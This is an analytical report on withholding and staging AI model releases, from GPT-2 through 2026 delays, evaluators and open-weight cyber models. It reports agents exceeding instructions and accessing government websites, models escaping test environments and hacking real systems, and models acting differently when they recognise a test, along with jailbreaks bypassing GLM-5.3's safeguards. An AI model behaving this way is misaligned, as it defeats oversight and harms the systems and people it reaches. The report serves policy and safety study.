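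OpenAI watched how people used the smaller versions of GPT-2 to help it decide about the larger ones. This works if harm grows gradually with size, so that the smaller versions cause some of the trouble the larger ones would. But if a model becomes useful to criminals only when its text needs almost no correction, the early stages will look safe even if the last one is not.

Shevlane estimates that the delay kept a model like the full GPT-2 from malicious users for between four and seven months, and calls the result a partial success. The delay also produced the partner studies, which replaced some guesses about how believable the model's text was and how well it could be detected with measurements. The studies did not test whether anyone was safer as a result.

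### Practising on a weak model

OpenAI's best defence is that staging the release set a precedent, which could be useful even if GPT-2 was not dangerous. Clark told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI had to create one because AI had none. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staging did little for a model that was so easy to copy, but that it might set a useful precedent.

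The GPT-2 release was a useful rehearsal because it exposed several mistakes when they could do little harm. OpenAI learned that other laboratories had no obvious person to call about an unreleased model, and it published a standard legal agreement for sharing models with outside researchers. Large companies also grew more cautious. In early 2020, Google withheld a chatbot and Microsoft withheld a model with 17 billion parameters, both partly because of concerns about risk.

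But practising on a model that turns out to be fairly harmless can make people less willing to believe the next warning. Clark returned to the decision in 2024, when he worked at Anthropic. In the passage Willison quotes, Clark compares such predictions to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when.

Later developers did not find staged release easy to repeat. In 2022 Stability AI planned to let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before releasing the model itself, but somebody leaked the model after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). OpenAI changed course with GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, by keeping the model on its own computers and letting people send it requests. Companies were still using this arrangement in 2026 for models they considered too risky to hand over.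 Shevlane found that the arrangement made GPT-3 easier for outside researchers to study. GPT-3 also cost at least ten times as much to train as GPT-2, so a student with free computing time from Google could no longer expect to copy it.

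## AI models held back in 2026: company review, restricted access and open weights

By 2026 American companies hosted their strongest models themselves, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3. Hosting makes a release partly reversible, because the company can add safeguards, ban users or switch the model off. A company cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

OpenAI and Anthropic held back hosted models several times in 2026, partly because some models had done damage before anyone outside the companies could use them.

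### OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it was delaying a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk that it would do things nobody had authorised. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without permission.

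OpenAI made the decision itself, using its own tests. The Associated Press mentions no outside reviewer and no condition that GPT-6.1 would have to meet before release. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, which left that judgment to the company. By November it had released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

The researchers who objected worked for a company that wanted to sell the model, so their objections deserve more weight than their approval would have. The flu board's first vote was more convincing for a similar reason, since its members had ties to the funder. But OpenAI did not publish enough detail about the tests for outsiders to judge whether the delay was necessary.

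### Anthropic delays training

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

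Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) also reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, though some news reports treated this as a six-week delay to a release. The company's misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests, were not yet good enough for more capable models, according to a passage quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

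The release pause is due to end when the classifiers improve. The training delay depends on Anthropic's progress on safety and security, which it plans to assess by January. Both conditions are clearer than OpenAI's, but Anthropic still decides whether it has met them. Outside evaluators were already working at the company, though Anthropic has not said that they took part in either decision.

Delaying training can prevent harm that withholding a finished model cannot. Johnson reports that during the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from test environments and in some cases hacked real systems. According to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), Anthropic had already paused some training for several weeks after two such incidents.

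Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The company had been listed for less than two weeks, and safety researchers who had once supported it were accusing it of speeding up the AI race. The pause may therefore have helped Anthropic commercially as well as set it back.

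### Did restricting Mythos help defenders?

Amodei says in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February. In April the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could by itself build complete cyber exploits, programs or techniques that use a flaw to break into a system. At first Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations working on cyber defence, through its Project Glasswing programme. It made Mythos-class models generally available in June, after strengthening their safeguards.

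By November, Anthropic was offering one underlying model in two forms. Fable, for general use, had strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Mythos was for work those safeguards would block, and only organisations that needed to do such work and had Anthropic's approval could use it.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By early September the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai) had published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model with similar cyber capabilities, so defenders had a head start of roughly four to five months.

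The number of flaws found doesn't fully measure that head start, because a flaw remains dangerous until users install a fix. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos, often more cheaply. If so, defenders might have found many of them without Glasswing. Attackers also needed Mythos less, which weakens the case for restricting it.

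OpenAI could also have ended the restriction, since its GPT-5.5 made a similar gain in cyber skills in April. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, both Anthropic and OpenAI require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security exploits. The restrictions worked while the few companies with such models agreed on them.

### What outside evaluators can see

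In October Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and desks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

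Such evaluators can learn much more than the board that reviewed the flu papers, because they can watch a model during training and question the staff who build it.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. This disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence that METR's errors differ from the company's, although much of METR's information came from Anthropic.

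Outsiders have little chance to check who was right. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Its motive could be safety, commercial interest or both. METR could at least disclose when its findings depended heavily on redacted material, so readers knew which findings they couldn't check for themselves.

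Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Its arrangement with Accenture makes that independence harder to judge. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluators, what they should be allowed to see or how they should report their findings.

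Anthropic keeps responsibility for its models' safety, so the arrangement resembles polling unusually well-informed peers. The evaluators would be a review board with authority only if their refusal could stop a release.

### Different judges, similar tests

Government institutes own no shares in the companies, but their errors may still be correlated with the companies' errors if both use the same tests. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it published the model's score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had used the same benchmark to assess the previous version. If ExploitBench doesn't test an important skill, a second team that runs it will probably miss that skill too.

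*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a weakness that affects many such tests. The security company Irregular put deliberate flaws into open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had made some use of code reconstructed from memory. This code sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes only supported what it had already found. Cutting off internet access does not prevent this, and Irregular had seen it in closed models too. Several laboratories could therefore agree that a model is good at finding new flaws when their tests have partly measured its memory.

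That mistake makes a model look more capable than it is. It would be more dangerous to judge a model safe when it behaves well only during tests. A model's reasoning sometimes includes a statement that it may be in a test, and the model may then act differently than it would in real use. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, warns that passing a test may even be a sign of deception.

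If a model can recognise all the evaluators' tests, the evaluators will share a bias towards release. They would need other kinds of evidence, such as training records and monitoring of the model's ordinary work. Employee-like access is valuable partly because it can provide this evidence.

Independent checks also appear to be rare in published alignment research. Navaie examined ten papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. The sample was small, and only one person coded it.

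### How far open models trail

Restricting a hosted model gives defenders time only until somebody publishes an open model with similar skills. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured that interval in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by comparing models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like closed models from February on the short tasks and like one from November 2025 on the longer attacks.

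The research group Epoch AI also estimates the gap. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers hacking skills, and another of the group's comparisons covers general ability.

| Source | Open models | Skill | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
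| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Leading models since January 2026 | General | 4 on average |

The methods differ, so the table does not show whether the gap widened again after GLM-5.2. AISI warned in July that its results could not predict whether open models would match the large jump Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3 came close within months. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. These figures do not measure how far open models trail in biology.

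A few months can make a large difference. If half of the systems still vulnerable to a flaw install a fix every three months, about 40% remain exposed after four months and about 10% after ten.

### Did attackers use open models?

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. It published test scores first, then spent two weeks on safety evaluations with vetted security partners before releasing the weights. The delay gave Z.ai a chance to stop the release, but it was far shorter than the nine months OpenAI took to release GPT-2.

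Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its assessment needs outside support, and Irregular's tests provide some. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 simulated attack scenarios and completed three, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. AISI notes that people with the weights can often easily remove the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, so even a model that usually refuses them offers limited protection.

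Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who found that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October. The weights had been out for little more than a month by then, and victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models.

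Attackers used open models that autumn, but the evidence does not show how much of the rise came from GLM-5.3. Some attackers also used resold access to hosted models, so restricting those models did not keep everyone out. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

### Testing the worst case

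Ordinary safety tests are a poor guide to the risks of an open release because users can retrain the model. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. They trained it on biological threat tasks while letting it browse the web, and separately trained it to solve hacking challenges.

The altered model still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its threshold for high risk. It may have been slightly better at biology than existing open models, but it was not much better. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

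This kind of test is much more informative than checking whether the original model refuses harmful requests. But it measures what one team could achieve with the methods of the time, and an attacker can apply better methods to the same weights years later. Comparing a model only with those already available can also miss how many small increases in danger add up, a weakness that appeared with GPT-2.

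### The case for openness

AISI describes several benefits of open models. Users can run them without sending private data to the developer, adapt them to their needs and rely on them without worrying that a company will change or withdraw them. Researchers can study the weights directly, as AISI's staff do for some safety work.

Open models can also cost much less. AISI estimates that one run of a simulated network attack cost about $85 with either of two closed Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The lower cost helps small organisations test their defences, but it also helps attackers.

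The open-weight model GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the article replies that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week, as criminals can.

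Both arguments are reasonable, and which is stronger depends on what the model can do. Most open models add useful abilities but little danger, so a general ban would block many models that should be released. The case for a delay is strongest when a new model can exploit flaws that defenders have not yet had time to fix.

### Racing is different from honest error

The unilateralist's curse describes AI companies poorly because they also have commercial motives, as Tonix did in the horsepox case. Suppose releasing a model would do the world a net harm of 1 but give its developer a private benefit of 1.5 on the same scale. A company that weighted the two equally would release the model even if it knew the harm exactly, so asking its peers for better estimates would not change its decision.

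A company that learns four rivals are holding back their models may see a chance to win their customers, whereas an honest researcher who learns that four colleagues have withheld the same result has a reason to hesitate. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would gain by racing whatever the others did, although all might be better off if everyone slowed down.

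Amodei believes competition can also encourage caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then usually become more interested in the same practices. He admits that this works best for a leading company, and that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

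Honest disagreement also occurs. For example, METR and Anthropic judged the early warning threshold differently. But honest disagreement is hard to separate from pressure to release, because a company under that pressure may also find optimistic evidence more convincing.

A company can also withhold a model needlessly for commercial reasons, exaggerating its danger to protect the company's lead or to win rules that burden rivals who publish their weights.

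### Common limits and legal duties

One way to stop cautious companies from losing ground is to have all developers pause together. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes that a developer pause some of its work if its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would hear of the result and pause related work, and all would resume only after meeting set safety thresholds. This would remove the advantage of continuing while others wait, provided every developer capable of the work took part.

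Amodei's November essay proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and would limit the pace of development. One proposal is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model could help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself. A fixed wait is easy to check and does not depend on a perfect test, but it helps only if people use the time to look for problems.

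Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reports that 1,224 staff at leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that domestic regulation may be a good place to start. However, US rules alone would not bind Z.ai, which is a Chinese company.

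The laws already in force mostly require developers to assess and report risks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market. Neither law requires approval before every release. In the United States, a voluntary White House framework provides for reviews of some closed models' cyber risks. According to The Next Web, it does not yet cover open models, although review before release matters most for them.

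### Review committees with named members

Navaie's paper, posted in July 2026, proposes a review procedure for hazardous material from AI safety research, such as model weights and prompts that make a model misbehave. Researchers who want to withhold something would need approval from a committee that includes the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and at least one outside expert. Work used to justify deploying a model would go to a more formal standing board.

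The committee would have to record five things:

- who could misuse the material, how and on what scale
- how likely and how serious the harm would be
- whether editing the material or limiting access would reduce the risk
- how much to release, from full publication to a delayed release
- when, or under what condition, to reconsider the decision

The committee's members would sign a public log stating what kind of material they had withheld and when they would review the decision. Anyone could challenge the restriction, and a new committee would hear the case, with at least half its members new to the case. This procedure would have helped in the horsepox case, where the journal committee kept its deliberations private. Navaie's procedure covers research rather than commercial products, but if it had applied to GPT-6.1, it would also have obliged OpenAI to name a condition for releasing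 the model.

But the procedure mainly guards against false withholding. A researcher who wants to publish everything requests no restrictions, so no committee meets. The person most likely to underestimate a danger would therefore be the least likely to face a review. To reduce false releases, developers would have to call the committee before publishing any model or method above an agreed level of capability, and accept its refusal.
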